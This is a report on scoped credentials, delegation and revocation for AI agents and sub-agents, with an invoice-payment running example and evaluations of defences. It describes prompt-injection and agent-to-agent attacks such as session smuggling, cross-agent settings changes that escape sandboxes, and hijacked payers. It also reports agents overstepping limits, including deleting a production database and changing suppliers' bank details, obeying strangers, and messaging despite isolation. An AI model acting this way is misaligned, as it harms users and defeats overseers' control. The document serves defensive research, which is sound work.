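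A sub-agent can keep its access much longer if it has a refresh token, a credential that a program trades for new access tokens. Jones and colleagues say that a token exchange will typically not return a refresh token, but they allow it for work that continues when the user is absent. If the issuer doesn't check Ana's consent at every renewal, a sub-agent could keep getting new access tokens after she withdraws her consent.

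What the company can still prevent depends on how far the work has gone, as Zhou and Zhang explain. For Ana's payment, the stages would be:

| Stage at 14:04 | What the company can do |
|---|---|
| The payer hasn't sent the request | Refuse it when it arrives |
| The payment service has the request but hasn't acted | Ask the service to cancel it |
| The request timed out | Block a retry, and ask the service whether the payment went through |
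| The money has left | Try to recover it |
| An outside service has a copy of the invoice | Ask the service to delete it |

In the third case, the company should count the $1,200 as spent from the shared budget until it knows whether the first request succeeded. If it releases the money for another payment and the first request later turns out to have succeeded, the agents will have spent it twice.

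### One sub-agent with two parents

Cascade revocation assumes that each sub-agent has one parent. Suppose the company runs a permanent supplier checker, which may read supplier records for either the invoice agent or a month-end agent. It has a helper of its own that looks up addresses:

```text
company -> invoice-agent   -> supplier-checker -> address-lookup
company -> month-end-agent -> supplier-checker
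```

The company now withdraws the invoice agent's delegation to the checker. A cascade that revokes the checker and everything below it would interrupt the month-end agent, whose own delegation is still valid. Liu and colleagues propose revoking the edge, meaning the single link between two agents. An agent then loses its authority only if every path from a trusted starting point to that agent used the edge. With G for the whole graph of delegations and e for the edge, the rule is:

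```text
agents to revoke = reach(G) − reach(G without e)
```

Here `reach` means all the agents to which a valid path leads.

| Delegation withdrawn | Agents still reachable | Agents to revoke |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice agent to checker | All four | None |
| Month-end agent to checker | All four | None |
| Both | The two parents | The checker and its helper |

For the last row, a program that worked out the first two rows separately and combined the results would wrongly revoke nobody, even though the checker has lost both parents. In tests on random graphs, Liu and colleagues found that this shortcut missed at least one agent in about 21% of cases on average. The program has to remove both edges before it compares the graphs, or update the graph after each removal.

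The surviving path must also carry the same permission. If the invoice agent had delegated access to cost centre A and the month-end agent had delegated access to B, the checker should lose access to A but keep access to B. The company must therefore apply the rule to each permission separately.

A service can check such a revocation without asking a central authority. It receives a signed list of all the agents that had authority, a valid path for each agent that keeps it, and a complete list of accepted delegations for each agent that loses it. The delegation lists prevent a dishonest sender from hiding a parent that still vouches for an agent losing authority. With 2,000 agents, checking the evidence took about half a second, and the service does this once per revocation rather than at every request.

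Liu and colleagues also tested the rule on workflows built with LangGraph, a framework for developing agents. They ran 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times each, and 13 of the 25 contained an agent with several parents. In 320 withdrawals that left another parent in place, edge revocation preserved the shared agent every time and the ordinary cascade never did. This result follows from the definitions, so it shows only that the software implements the rule correctly. Because the researchers designed the workflows themselves, the tests don't show how often companies will face the problem.

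The invoice company can avoid much of it by using separate tokens for each run. Tokens form a tree even when the agents don't, because each token is derived from one earlier token. The issuer can cancel the checker's token from Ana's run, and any tokens derived from it, without affecting the month-end run. Edge revocation matters more when a shared agent has lasting permissions granted by several parents.

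The rule doesn't fit cases where an attacker has taken over the checker itself, because the company should then revoke all of the checker's authority, whoever granted it. It also doesn't fit an agent that needs approval from two managers at once, since losing either approval should stop the agent.

### Log volume and privacy

An agent framework produces far more events than delegations. The 500 LangGraph runs generated 10,500 raw events and 2,000 delegation decisions. The company could keep the delegations for years and the raw events for a few months. The invoices and messages in the models' context take up more space and are the most sensitive part of the log.

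Tokens also carry personal data out of the company. A service that verifies bank accounts doesn't need Ana's identity to run a check she requested, yet an ordinary token would give it her email address and the names of the company's internal agents. Jones and colleagues advise including only necessary data, which they say may mean keeping the user anonymous or pseudonymous.

The issuer could put `user-83f0` in the token and keep the link to Ana in its own records. If it gives each outside service a different pseudonym, the services can't easily combine their data about her. If the permanent log also uses a pseudonym, the company can later delete the link to Ana without altering the log.

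Hiding part of the chain makes splicing harder to detect, because an outsider can't tell a deliberate omission from a forged history. *Delegation Chain Splicing* recommends replacing a hidden step with a signed statement that the step was removed.

### Chains across organisations

Once the outside service passes the work to its own agents, the invoice company can no longer trace or stop the whole chain, because the two companies have different issuers and neither has a complete record. In the LangGraph tests, a revocation cascade that stopped at one organisation's boundary was incomplete in all 880 cases where an agent on the other side should also have lost its authority.

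A common format, such as McGuinness's proposed profile for `act`, would solve part of the problem, but the profile leaves each organisation to decide who may act for whom. The receiving organisation must also enforce the same restrictions as the sender. Hasbini describes token exchanges in which one organisation enforces a token's restrictions and the next treats it as a plain bearer token.

Edge revocation can work across organisations, but Liu and colleagues assume that the organisations have exchanged public keys, sign truthful lists of accepted delegations and share a signed list of agents. The scheme also relies on another system to deliver revocation notices. A group of close partners might set this up, but it's a lot to ask of a company that only wants to check a supplier's bank account.

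For that job, the invoice company can keep the data on its own server and require the outside service to present its token with each request. The company can then start refusing requests at any time, even if it doesn't know which of the service's agents sent them. The company should also give the service a random reference for the run, and the contract should cover how long the service keeps its logs and how quickly it stops work after a notice. If a payment goes wrong, investigators at both companies can use that reference to match their records without exchanging Ana's name.

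## What tests and incidents show

Some researchers have tested whether services reject credentials that are forged, expired or widened to grant extra permissions. Others have given a manipulated agent valid credentials and counted how often it still did harm. The second kind of test is better evidence of what scoped identities prevent. Any scheme with working cryptography should pass the first kind, but a service that passes can still carry out a harmful request from an agent with a valid token.

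### Limits on a whole session

In *Bounded Agents*, published in August 2026, Muruaga puts a gateway between the agents and their tools. Besides narrowing scopes at each delegation, the gateway keeps a history of the types of action that the parent and its sub-agents have taken during the session. Every request has to pass six checks:

1. The agent has a verifiable identity in the delegation chain.
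2. Its scope and budget cover the action, and the action doesn't complete a forbidden combination.
3. The request belongs to the current task and policy version.
4. A high-impact action has a single-use approval.
5. The log is available to record the action.
6. The action fits the task that the user declared before the session began.

The forbidden combinations address a danger that narrowing does not. An agent may need to read invoices on some runs and email suppliers on others, but if it can do both on the same run, it can email the invoices to a stranger. If the company forbids this pair, the gateway blocks the email once any agent in the session has read an invoice. When Ana's task requires both actions, her declaration can lift the ban for that session.

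Muruaga tried the gateway on three public collections of attacks:

| Attack | Succeeded without the gateway | Succeeded with it | Main protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent, stealing data | 100% | 0% | Forbidden combinations |
| InjecAgent, direct harm | 100% | 60.4% | Forbidden combinations |
| ASB, disruptive attacks | 100% | 0% | Forbidden combinations |
| ASB, stealthy attacks | 100% | 30% | Forbidden combinations |
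| AgentDojo, sending data or money out | 75–100% | 0% | Forbidden combinations |
| AgentDojo, destroying data | 38.6% | 4.0% | Declared task |
| AgentDojo, manipulating records | 90.5% | 12.1% | Declared task |

Muruaga ran no model in the InjecAgent and ASB tests. Each case supplied an attacker's tool call, and Muruaga recorded whether the gateway blocked it, so by design every attack succeeded without the gateway. In AgentDojo, which simulates banking, travel, messaging and office tools, Muruaga ran Claude Haiku 4.5 on 609 pairings of a user's task with an attack. Muruaga inserted the attacker's call after the agent's first legitimate call, as if the attacker controlled the model.

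Zhou and Zhang want tests to examine both what the agent did and which unauthorized effects remained possible. This prevents a model's caution from making the gateway look more secure than it is. In an ordinary test, an agent that ignores most malicious text scores well even if its credentials would have allowed every attack.

The results depend heavily on how well the administrator writes the rules. When Muruaga removed one forbidden pair from the list, the success rate of data theft in InjecAgent rose from 0% to 39.9%. The stealthy ASB attacks that got through used two data-export tools, which the test's classifier had labelled as write tools. In AgentDojo, 14 of the 18 successful attacks used the same type of action as the user's task, such as creating a calendar event. The other four deleted files and succeeded because the rules didn't forbid combining reading with deleting.

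Muruaga attributes none of the reductions in the table to narrowing scopes between agents. He tested narrowing together with the other controls in 99 scenarios with chains of two to eight hops, and the software gave the expected answer every time. This is good evidence that the software follows his rules, but it doesn't measure how much harm narrowing prevents.

The gateway also stopped some legitimate work. Across 949 pairings in AgentDojo, Claude Sonnet 4.6's completion rate for user tasks fell by 13.9 percentage points when the gateway refused everything that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when a simulated person could give approvals. In the banking tests, completion fell from 68.8% to 50.0% without approvals and to 58.8% with them. The gateway made 99% of its decisions in under a quarter of a millisecond on an idle laptop processor.

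### Limits on each tool call

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) restricts the details of individual calls with rules such as "send messages only to Alice", whereas the gateway in *Bounded Agents* doesn't check whether those details are harmful. A language model writes the first set of rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent gathers more information. A solver then checks whether each change would allow anything new. Changes that only narrow the rules take effect immediately, and others need approval.

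In one example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that arrived by email. At first the agent may only search for that email. The tasks are to summarise the user's recent emails and post the summary to the user's Slack, so the model proposes permission to read those emails and send Slack messages. One of the emails contains a hidden instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider. If this instruction leads the model to propose permission to send email, the solver flags the change and the approver can refuse it.

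When GPT-4o ran the agent and wrote the rules, 39.9% of the AgentDojo attacks succeeded without Progent and only 1.0% with it. For ASB, the figures were 70.3% without it and 3.9% with it. The agents completed about as many tasks with Progent as without it. Shi and colleagues obtained these results with an approver that accepted every expansion automatically, the least strict setting they tried. When a person reviewed the initial rules and every expansion on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of the changes were expansions, so the reviewer had few to consider.

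*Progent* offers less protection when the rules are wrong. Most failures on ASB involved harmful tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that people make mistakes when they write rules by hand, and that hostile text in a tool's results may cause an update to loosen the rules. Requiring approval for updates helps with the latter only if the approver notices what is wrong.

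A company using a newer model should expect a smaller improvement from Progent, because fewer attacks succeed to begin with. Progent reduced the share of AgentDojo attacks that succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4 from 6.8% to 0.5%. Muruaga cites a competition with 272,000 attacks in which all 13 frontier models were vulnerable, with success rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. Even the lowest rate would be a problem for an agent that reads thousands of invoices from strangers.

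Shi and colleagues also tested a coordinator with six sub-agents for jobs such as banking, email and travel. Progent stopped more than 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. The researchers applied one set of rules to the whole group because every agent worked for the same user. The result supports checking a group's tool calls, but it doesn't show whether giving each sub-agent a narrower credential would add protection.

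Muruaga compared his gateway, which restricts combinations of actions, with an older version of Progent that used handwritten rules to restrict individual calls. No attack succeeded against either system in the AgentDojo environments he could test, and the agents completed similar shares of their tasks with each.

### Forged tokens and uninvited agents

Prakash (2026), in *AIP*, tried six attacks on the Agent Identity Protocol, 100 times each. Its software rejected all 600 attempts, while a service without authentication accepted all of them. An ordinary signed token was enough to stop four of the attacks:

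| Attack | Ordinary signed token | Agent Identity Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Using a tool that the token doesn't cover | Rejected | Rejected |
| Presenting an expired token | Rejected | Rejected |
| Presenting a token signed with the wrong key | Rejected | Rejected |
| Altering a token | Rejected | Rejected |
| Delegating beyond the maximum depth | Accepted | Rejected |
| Delegating without stating a purpose | Accepted | Rejected |

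The protocol's advantage in the last two rows comes from fields that the ordinary token didn't have. An issuer that counts actors could enforce a depth limit too, so the comparison doesn't show that token exchange would have failed. Prakash lists a test against a real OAuth system as future work. Repeating each attack 100 times adds little evidence, because the software applies the same fixed rules every time.

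Comparing the identity protocol with no authentication has some basis in practice. Prakash cites a scan by the security company Knostic that found about 2,000 servers using the Model Context Protocol, none of which had authentication. Better credentials would also add little delay for these servers. In ten trials with a parent and a sub-agent running on Gemini 2.5 Flash, the identity protocol added an average of 2.35 milliseconds to tasks that took about 2.7 seconds.

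*SAGA* (2025) tests a system that controls which agents may contact each other. Users register their agents with a central service, the Provider, and list who may contact each agent. An agent that accepts a contact issues a token that works only with the other agent's key, for a limited time and number of requests.

The tests used eight kinds of attacker. The system stopped attackers that:

- lacked a valid certificate
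- had no token
- used an expired or exhausted token
- presented another agent's registration details
- presented another agent's token
- weren't on the victim's contact list
- tried to register copies of themselves without a person

The eighth attacker had a valid token and reached its victim. It could keep sending requests until the token expired or reached its limit, or until the victim's owner blocked it from getting another. A manipulated invoice agent would be in the same position, and its token would not restrict what it could persuade another agent to do.

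An attacker can also copy an agent along with its keys and tokens. *SAGA* counts this as containment because the copy gets no more authority than the original. But both programs then act under the same name, so the name doesn't show which one took an action.

The system added about 0.17 seconds to tasks that took between 28 seconds and six minutes. *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (2026) describes the Provider as both the registry and the enforcer of contact policies. An attacker who controlled the Provider could therefore undermine both functions. None of the eight tests covers that case.

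### Attacks from one agent on another

On 31 October 2025, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published a demonstration of "agent session smuggling". In it, a financial assistant with access to a user's portfolio asked a malicious research assistant for market news. The research assistant sent extra messages before returning the news.

In one version, the research assistant asked what looked like clarifying questions, and the financial assistant gradually revealed its instructions, its tools and its conversation with the user. In the other, the financial assistant bought ten shares that the user hadn't asked for. An ordinary chat window would probably have shown the user only the final answer.

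The research assistant never had permission to trade. It persuaded the financial assistant to make the purchase with the financial assistant's own credential, so narrowing the research assistant's credential wouldn't have prevented it. A credential for the financial assistant that covered only this task would have blocked the purchase, because the user had asked only for a portfolio report and news. If the user had also asked for a trade, limits on which stock the financial assistant could buy and how much would have reduced the damage.

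A scoped identity would have done little to prevent the leak, because the conversation was already in the financial assistant's context. The company would have had to restrict what the assistant could send to the other agent, or give the assistant less information. Unit 42 recommends signed descriptions of agents to prevent impersonation, but acknowledges they don't stop an attacker from subverting a trusted agent. It also recommends confirming sensitive actions through a channel the model can't influence.

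*Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation* (Embrace The Red, September 2025) describes an attack on coding agents that share a computer. A manipulated agent changes another agent's settings to give it extra capabilities, which can let the second agent escape its sandbox. Willison (2025), using the example of GitHub Copilot and Claude Code, writes that agents had begun to protect their own settings, but running several agents together reopened the problem. Kaplan (2026) found in *Privilege Escalation via Confused Deputies in Coding Agents* that the technique still worked in March 2026.

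The attack misused write access to files on the shared machine. Separate names for the agents would help an investigator but wouldn't stop one agent from changing the other's settings if both still ran under the developer's account. The attack would fail if the operating system gave each agent its own account or container, without permission to write to the other's settings. Narrower tokens for cloud services wouldn't help, because the agent doesn't need a cloud service to edit a local file.

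The Cloud Security Alliance's *Control the Chain, Secure the System* uses both attacks to argue for scoped permissions and a cryptographic record of delegation. The argument for scoped permissions is sound if the permissions also limit the parent agent and cover local files. Even a perfect record of delegation would not have stopped the share purchase or the change to the settings.

*AgentCore or AgentSore*, by the security vendor Mitigant, describes how a role that Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore created automatically let any agent read or alter another agent's memory and run code under another agent's role. Giving each agent a separate role, limited to that agent's resources, would have blocked these actions. Amazon now notes in its documentation that the automatic roles are for development and testing.

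These were all demonstrations. Unit 42 hadn't seen session smuggling used outside its own tests, and none of the accounts documents a theft from a real victim. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) lists four security flaws that vendors have since patched. They are evidence of weaknesses in real products, but not of losses. One flaw in Claude Code let a malicious code repository steal a user's API keys before the user had agreed to trust the repository. A short-lived credential bound to a private key would have been much less useful to a thief who couldn't also use the private key.

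*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira) describes a less controlled experiment that produced more varied failures. Twenty researchers spent two weeks in a live laboratory testing agents that had email accounts, files and the ability to run commands. The eleven documented cases include agents that obeyed people other than their owners and were vulnerable to impersonation. Proof of identity would help against impersonation. To stop an agent from using its owner's authority for a stranger, services must also apply the stranger's permissions to the request.

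### Harm with valid credentials

In *Bounded Agents*, 60.4% of the direct-harm attacks in InjecAgent still succeeded with all the combination rules in place. Each of these attacks needed only one permitted action. Prakash states that the Agent Identity Protocol also does not protect against misuse of permitted tools.

Restricting the details of a call can close part of this gap. A token that allows one payment of $1,200 for invoice 1041 is much safer than one that allows payments in general. But if the supplier never delivered the goods, the payment is still a mistake, and the company can't detect that from the token. It needs other evidence, such as a warehouse delivery record.

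Agents can also misuse a permission without an attacker. Rashidi cites a study in which coding agents took harmless but unrequested actions at rates of up to 17.1%. None of the access-control papers in his survey of 39 works addresses this behaviour. A task-specific credential would block an unrequested action only if the task's permissions didn't cover it.

Combinations of actions are harder to control because each action looks acceptable by itself. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources and concluded that the two main unsolved problems in authorizing agents are limiting accumulated actions and enforcing decisions at the moment of each tool call.

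A ban on pairs of actions can miss a longer sequence. An agent might read a confidential document, copy it into another file and send that file through an internal channel without completing a forbidden pair. Muruaga's gateway can catch this with a rule against the whole sequence, but someone has to anticipate that sequence.

A system could instead track whether the agents have handled sensitive data. An agent that had read only a public tax table could then still send email, which a strict ban on combining reading and sending would prevent. In Muruaga's simulation of a simplified version, 1.7% of the attempted data thefts in InjecAgent succeeded, compared with none under his combination rules. The approach needs accurate labels, since an invoice wrongly marked as public could still be sent outside the company.

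Agents can also split a harmful combination of actions between them. Muruaga's shared history catches this within a session, provided every action passes through the same gateway and the gateway decides requests one at a time. But the history resets with each new session. He tried 24 variants of attacks designed with full knowledge of his system, and the only one that succeeded read the data in one session and sent it in another.

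At the invoice company, a reader could save the contents of confidential invoices to a shared folder during Ana's run. An email agent working for someone else could find the file an hour later and send it out. Both agents would have valid credentials, and each session's history would look harmless. To detect the connection, the company would need to record where the file came from and apply the invoices' restrictions to the new file.

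Agents can also relay requests, as the research assistant in Unit 42's demonstration did. Prakash suggests looking for collusion in the delegation record, but two agents can cooperate without delegating to each other. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had exchanged messages. Companies should therefore also test whether the separation between their agents works.

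### Missing measurements

None of these tests compares how the same group of agents performs with a shared credential and with narrower credentials for each sub-agent. So nobody has yet measured the effect of the central idea, that a sub-agent should hold less authority than its parent. Without payment rights, a hijacked reading agent can't make a payment itself, but it's not known how often this prevents a loss, or how often the attacker gets the reading agent to mislead the paying agent instead.

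There is also no evidence from production. Prakash ran all his tests on a single machine, and Muruaga used only synthetic benchmarks. Real companies have old services, forgotten accounts and administrators who make mistakes, so results there could be considerably worse. Rashidi criticises the enforcement systems he reviewed for assuming that policy writers are honest and for not addressing mistakes in policies. He cites a test of 1,709 lists of forbidden commands from public code, in which between 69.0% and 98.6% could be bypassed, depending on the type of bypass.

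It is also unclear how many tasks fail because of these restrictions. Muruaga found that agents completed clearly fewer tasks on AgentDojo, while Shi and colleagues, using different models and settings, found little or no drop with Progent. *SAGA* reports that its agents completed three types of task, which is too few to estimate a failure rate. MiniScope's figures on permission requests come from simulated users. None of these results shows how often employees would wait for an approval, give up, or lend the agent a login to finish the work.

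Researchers could answer some of these questions with an experiment at the invoice company. They would run the same parent, reader and payer agents on the same invoices under three arrangements: one shared credential, separate names with equal permissions, and separate credentials with narrower permissions. They would insert the same attacks each time, including some that need two agents to cooperate. They would then measure the money and data lost, the legitimate payments that failed, and the time people spent on approvals.

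## How scoped agent identities compare with service accounts

Advocates of agent identities often compare them with a badly run service account, which several programs share and which has a broad role and a key that lasts for months. A company could fix all three faults without adopting anything designed for agents, by giving each program its own workload identity, checking the program by attestation and issuing certificates that expire within a day. A fair comparison therefore needs separate columns for badly run service accounts, well-run workload identities and agent identities.

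| | Service account, as often run | Workload identity, run well | Scoped agent identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| What one identity covers | Several programs or agents | One program | One deployment, with a separate credential for each run and each sub-agent |
| Lifetime of the credential | Months or years | Minutes to a day | Minutes |
| When someone decides the permissions | At setup | At setup, unless the company narrows them for each session | At the start of each run, within limits fixed in advance |
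| Acting for users | The account's own rights apply, whoever asks | The program needs a separate token for the user | The issuer checks the user's rights and the agent's, and puts both names in the token |
| Starting sub-agents | They share the key | They share the identity, unless they run as separate programs | Each gets a credential no wider than its parent's |
| Attribution | The log shows the account | The log shows the program | The log shows the user, the agent and the run |
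| Revocation | Cancelling the key stops everything that uses it | Stops one program on all its runs | Can stop one run, or one sub-agent and those below it |
| Running cost | One account and one key to look after | An issuer, attestation and a rule for each program | All of that, plus scope policies, delegation records and services that can enforce them |

### The same fraud in each column

Suppose the invoice company runs the reader and the payer as separate programs, and hidden text in an invoice takes over one of them. Under a workload identity, the payer has the usual limits of $5,000 per invoice and $20,000 per day.

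| Hijacked agent | Shared service account | Workload identity | Scoped agent identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | Can pay up to $20,000 a day | Can't pay | Can't pay |
| Payer | Can pay up to $20,000 a day | Can pay up to $20,000 a day | Can pay $1,200, for invoice 1041 |

A workload identity is enough to keep the reader from making payments, but limiting the payer to $1,200 requires a credential for the particular run. The company could also issue such a credential to an ordinary program, provided the payment service can enforce a limit on the amount. AWS similarly lets a program narrow a role for one session. A company that adds limits for each run, tokens for users and records of delegation to its workload identities has built scoped agent identities, even if it calls them something else.

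Both improvements depend on an issuer, which becomes an attractive target. Help Net Security's *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (2026) describes an attack that NIST uses as a warning. Foreign attackers forged tokens with a stolen commercial signing key, got into government email accounts and took more than 60,000 emails from one agency. Short token lifetimes don't prevent this, because a thief with the signing key can keep making new tokens. A company that replaces fifty static keys with one issuer has fewer secrets to protect, but losing the issuer's signing key would be much worse than losing one of the static keys.

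### Shortcuts that NIST found

In its August 2026 post, NIST described how organisations were giving agents access, drawing on public comments and conversations with people in the field. Four of the practices concern the credentials and permissions that agents receive:

| Practice | What can go wrong | What NIST recommends or points to |
|---|---|---|
| Giving an agent a person's login | Nobody can tell whether the person or the agent acted | A separate identity for the agent, bound to its user or operator |
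| Static keys and long-lived tokens | Anyone with a copy can use them | Short-lived, narrow tokens for one audience, with proof of possession |
| Broad access | An agent uses data or tools that nobody expected, and may delete a whole dataset | Rich Authorization Requests and Transaction Tokens |
| Running an agent under a local user account | The agent impersonates the user, with all the user's access | A hardened harness or a container |

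According to NIST, keys often end up unprotected in configuration files, text documents and logs. Some developers also give long-lived credentials to agents that exist only briefly. Moving to a modern authorization system doesn't automatically narrow anyone's access, because a company can carry over its broad roles.

NIST also warns about consent fatigue, which it compares to an attack where someone keeps sending a user login prompts until they accept one. The Model Context Protocol lets an agent ask the user for more information partway through a task, which could include a password. The protocol includes a warning against asking for passwords this way.

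NIST calls these the same problems that have troubled identity systems for decades. Most of its list therefore supports the middle column of the comparison. A company that already gives its ordinary programs short-lived keys and narrow roles would have much less to change for agents.

*An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account* (Bradshaw, 2026) describes a hypothetical team that, on a tight deadline, lets a purchasing agent reuse an existing service account with broad permissions. Two weeks later, auditors find orders outside company policy and contracts renewed at old prices. The agent has also changed suppliers' bank details while "fixing" data, and the finance system approved the changes automatically. A fixed program might have used the same account for years without anyone noticing the unnecessary permissions, because nothing in its code used them.

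*An AI agent is not a service app*, published by the identity company Okta in June 2026, describes an incident at PocketOS in which a coding agent found a long-lived credential with too much authority and used it to delete a production database in seconds. Giving the agent its own identity would not have been enough to prevent this, because the agent used a credential it had found, and that credential also needed to be removed.

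### How common the problem is

In a SailPoint survey cited by NHIMG, an industry group concerned with the identities of programs and machines, 80% of organisations said their agents had already acted beyond their intended scope, and 44% said they had policies to govern them. These percentages need care because they are self-reported, and SailPoint sells identity software, so it has an interest in the answer. "Beyond intended scope" could also cover anything from opening an unnecessary file to deleting a database.

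NHIMG also states that 97% of non-human identities have excessive privileges. That figure covers all kinds of programs, so it is weak evidence about agents in particular, and its meaning depends on how much unused access counts as excessive. A program with one unused permission is much less dangerous than one that can delete every customer record.

The scan of Model Context Protocol servers that Prakash cites is better evidence in one respect, because it examined running systems instead of surveying companies. But a security company did the scan, and the number of servers without authentication doesn't show how many agents use a shared account or how much those agents can do.

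ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that more than 400 participants at a NIST workshop in May 2026 discussed stronger governance of the service accounts, credentials and permissions that agents use. A group at the OpenID Foundation (2026) told NIST that agent systems need fine-grained answers from identity infrastructure that is still maturing. This suggests that many companies would have to build what the middle column describes before they could add what's in the right-hand one, though the group didn't give a number.

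### Choosing actions at run time

The argument that agents need more than service accounts rests on several differences between agents and ordinary programs. In its concept paper, NIST asked how AI agents differ from other software agents and how their architectures differ from microservices, the small programs that make up many large applications.

The Coalition for Secure AI says that agents are short-lived, work on bounded tasks and behave unpredictably. Okta says that administrators can predict what an ordinary application will do, but not what an agent will.

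This is a good reason to decide permissions for each run, but it doesn't require a new type of account. A company can already start an ordinary program with a short-lived role and narrow that role for one session. With either type of account, the company still has to work out what the run needs, because an agent identity that can pay any invoice is no safer than a service account that can.

Predictability is also a matter of degree. A program that lets staff run any database query can do things its developers never thought of, while an agent with one tool and a fixed list of suppliers can do very little. A program's tools and permissions matter more than whether the administrator labels it an "agent" or a "service".

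### Acting for many users, and Okta's test

A service account has one set of rights, while an agent may work for an engineer and then for the finance director. Web applications have also served many users for years, and on-behalf-of tokens exist for this purpose, but Okta tested one way this can fail.

Okta set up a server that gave agents access to employees' pay data through the Model Context Protocol. It defined separate permissions for reading one's own pay, reading everyone's pay and changing anyone's pay. For each of three users with different rights, the agent made three requests, each for more access than the last. Okta ran all nine requests under each of two arrangements. In one, the agent was registered as a service app, Okta's term for an application with its own account, and used token exchange to act for the user. In the other, the agent had its own identity and used Cross-App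 Access, a protocol for passing a user's authority between applications.

The table shows which arrangement issued a token with the requested permissions:

| User and rights | Read own pay | Also read everyone's pay | Also change pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charlie, an engineer: own pay only | Both | Service app only | Service app only |
| Alice, a pay planner: read everyone's pay | Both | Both | Service app only |
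| Bob, in the finance chief's office: all three | Both | Both | Both |

The service app received all nine tokens, and three of them exceeded the user's rights. The agent with its own identity received six, all within the user's rights.

The tokens Okta published show how this happened. For Charlie's second request, the service app received a token with his email address as the subject, permission to read everyone's pay and a lifetime of one hour. The token had no `act` field. By the token exchange standard's definitions, it is close to an impersonation token, but it carries more authority than Charlie has.

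In the other arrangement, Okta's identity service first signed a statement that named Charlie as the user and the agent as the actor, and that expired after five minutes. The statement still included the request to read everyone's pay. When the agent tried to exchange the statement for an access token, the pay server's authorization policy rejected the whole request instead of trimming it to Charlie's own pay.

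Okta sells the product that did better and helped write the protocol behind it. It says that only the identity model changed between the two runs, but it also explains that the service-app path applies only the app's rights and ignores the user's. So the comparison changed both how the agent was represented and whether the server checked what Charlie could do. An issuer can still make that check with token exchange. Red Hat's demonstration compared the user's permissions with the agent's, and a strict issuer could do the same for a service app.

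The test is therefore useful evidence that a token with a user's name in it may allow more than that user is permitted to do, but weak evidence that the remedy has to be a separate class of identity. It measured only which tokens the server would issue, not how often an agent would request more access than it should have.

Both arrangements also let Bob's agent get permission to change everyone's pay, because Bob has that permission. Even if Bob only wanted to check his own salary, hidden text could lead his agent to change someone's pay unless the agent's credential was limited to that task.

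### Sub-agents without a program of their own

Attestation can't distinguish a sub-agent from a parent that runs in the same process, and a service account designed for one program gives both the same authority.

An issuer can still register the sub-agent and give it a credential when the parent's host program requests one, but the issuer then has to trust the host to deliver the credential to the right sub-agent. The same is true of an agent identity issued this way. To get independent evidence, the company has to run the sub-agent as a separate program or in a separate container.

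Spruce Systems (2026), an identity company, proposed in its comments to NIST that the environment an agent runs in be treated like a container for ordinary software, and be assigned an identity and a set of capabilities along with its storage and network access. On this view, existing workload identity covers much of the problem but lacks a link between the identity and what the agent may do.

There are too many sub-agents for an administrator to create an account for each one by hand. If the invoice company does 100 runs a day, and each starts one reader and one payer, it starts 200 sub-agents a day, or 73,000 a year. Nobody could review that many accounts. The company can instead keep two lasting names, `invoice-reader` and `invoice-payer`, and have the issuer create a new credential with a run identifier, rather than a new account, each time a sub-agent starts.

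### Agents that their input can redirect

Someone who controls an agent's input may be able to control its actions. The same is true of ordinary software with a flaw, such as Hardy's compiler or a database open to SQL injection.

Engineers can fix those flaws, but David C doubts that they can ever fully remove prompt injection. A company should therefore expect a working agent to attempt harmful actions sometimes, even when its software has no known bug. Excess permissions are thus more dangerous for an agent than for a program with fixed behavior, as in Bradshaw's purchasing example.

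It doesn't follow that the two need different protections. Narrow permissions, short lifetimes and separate credentials limit the damage in both cases.

A better argument against the shared account is that it makes recovering from a hijacked agent harder. According to ExecutiveGov, participants in NIST's workshop found that isolating one machine may not contain such an agent, because it can reach many tools and services from elsewhere. The company has to revoke the agent's authority. If six other programs use the same account, disabling it stops them too, so an administrator may hesitate while deciding whether the alarm is real.

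These differences are a strong reason to use per-run limits, checks on the user's rights and separate credentials for sub-agents, but a weaker reason to give agents their own type in the company's directory. A separate type mostly makes administration easier. An administrator can list all the agents, give each an owner, review their access more often than that of other programs and forbid all of them to change payroll. Okta adds that an identity assigned by the platform that hosts the agent isn't enough for this, because the company can't review or cancel it alongside its other accounts. A company could get many of the same benefits by labelling its service accounts carefully, though it would depend on every team to apply the labels.

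### Extending existing systems or starting again

NIST and the Coalition for Secure AI both want to extend the identity systems that companies already have. The Coalition warns against building separate ones for agents. It would add owners, risk tiers and a lifecycle to existing directories, delegation to existing OAuth servers, and task and risk information to existing access policies. This saves money and makes it easier to shut agents down when their owner leaves. With separate systems, a company that dismissed an employee might cancel her account but leave her agents running.

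The majority view seems to be that existing identity standards should evolve to cover agents. Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's digital identity work, said at the FIDO Alliance's Authenticate 2026 conference that more people wanted this than wanted something revolutionary, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) found a similar pattern in responses to a separate NIST request about securing agents, where respondents agreed that NIST's existing digital identity guidelines were the right foundation but incomplete for agents. Several companies also asked for distinct agent identities, sometimes in forms that matched what they sell. For example, GoDaddy, which sells domain names, proposed a naming service for agents based on domain names.

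Aegis Labs (2026) told NIST that systems designed for people and service accounts don't extend cleanly to agents, and proposed a third class of actor with its own authorization model. A reader commented on NIST's August post that permissions control what an agent can access but not what it does with that access, which is one possible reason to hold this view.

Changing the agent's class wouldn't solve the problem, though the reader is right about permissions. When a payment service receives a valid request for $1,200, labeling the agent a "third class of actor" doesn't show why it made the request. A new authorization model would have to supply better evidence about the task, and companies can already add such evidence to existing tokens. The Coalition suggests doing this with claims about intent and context.

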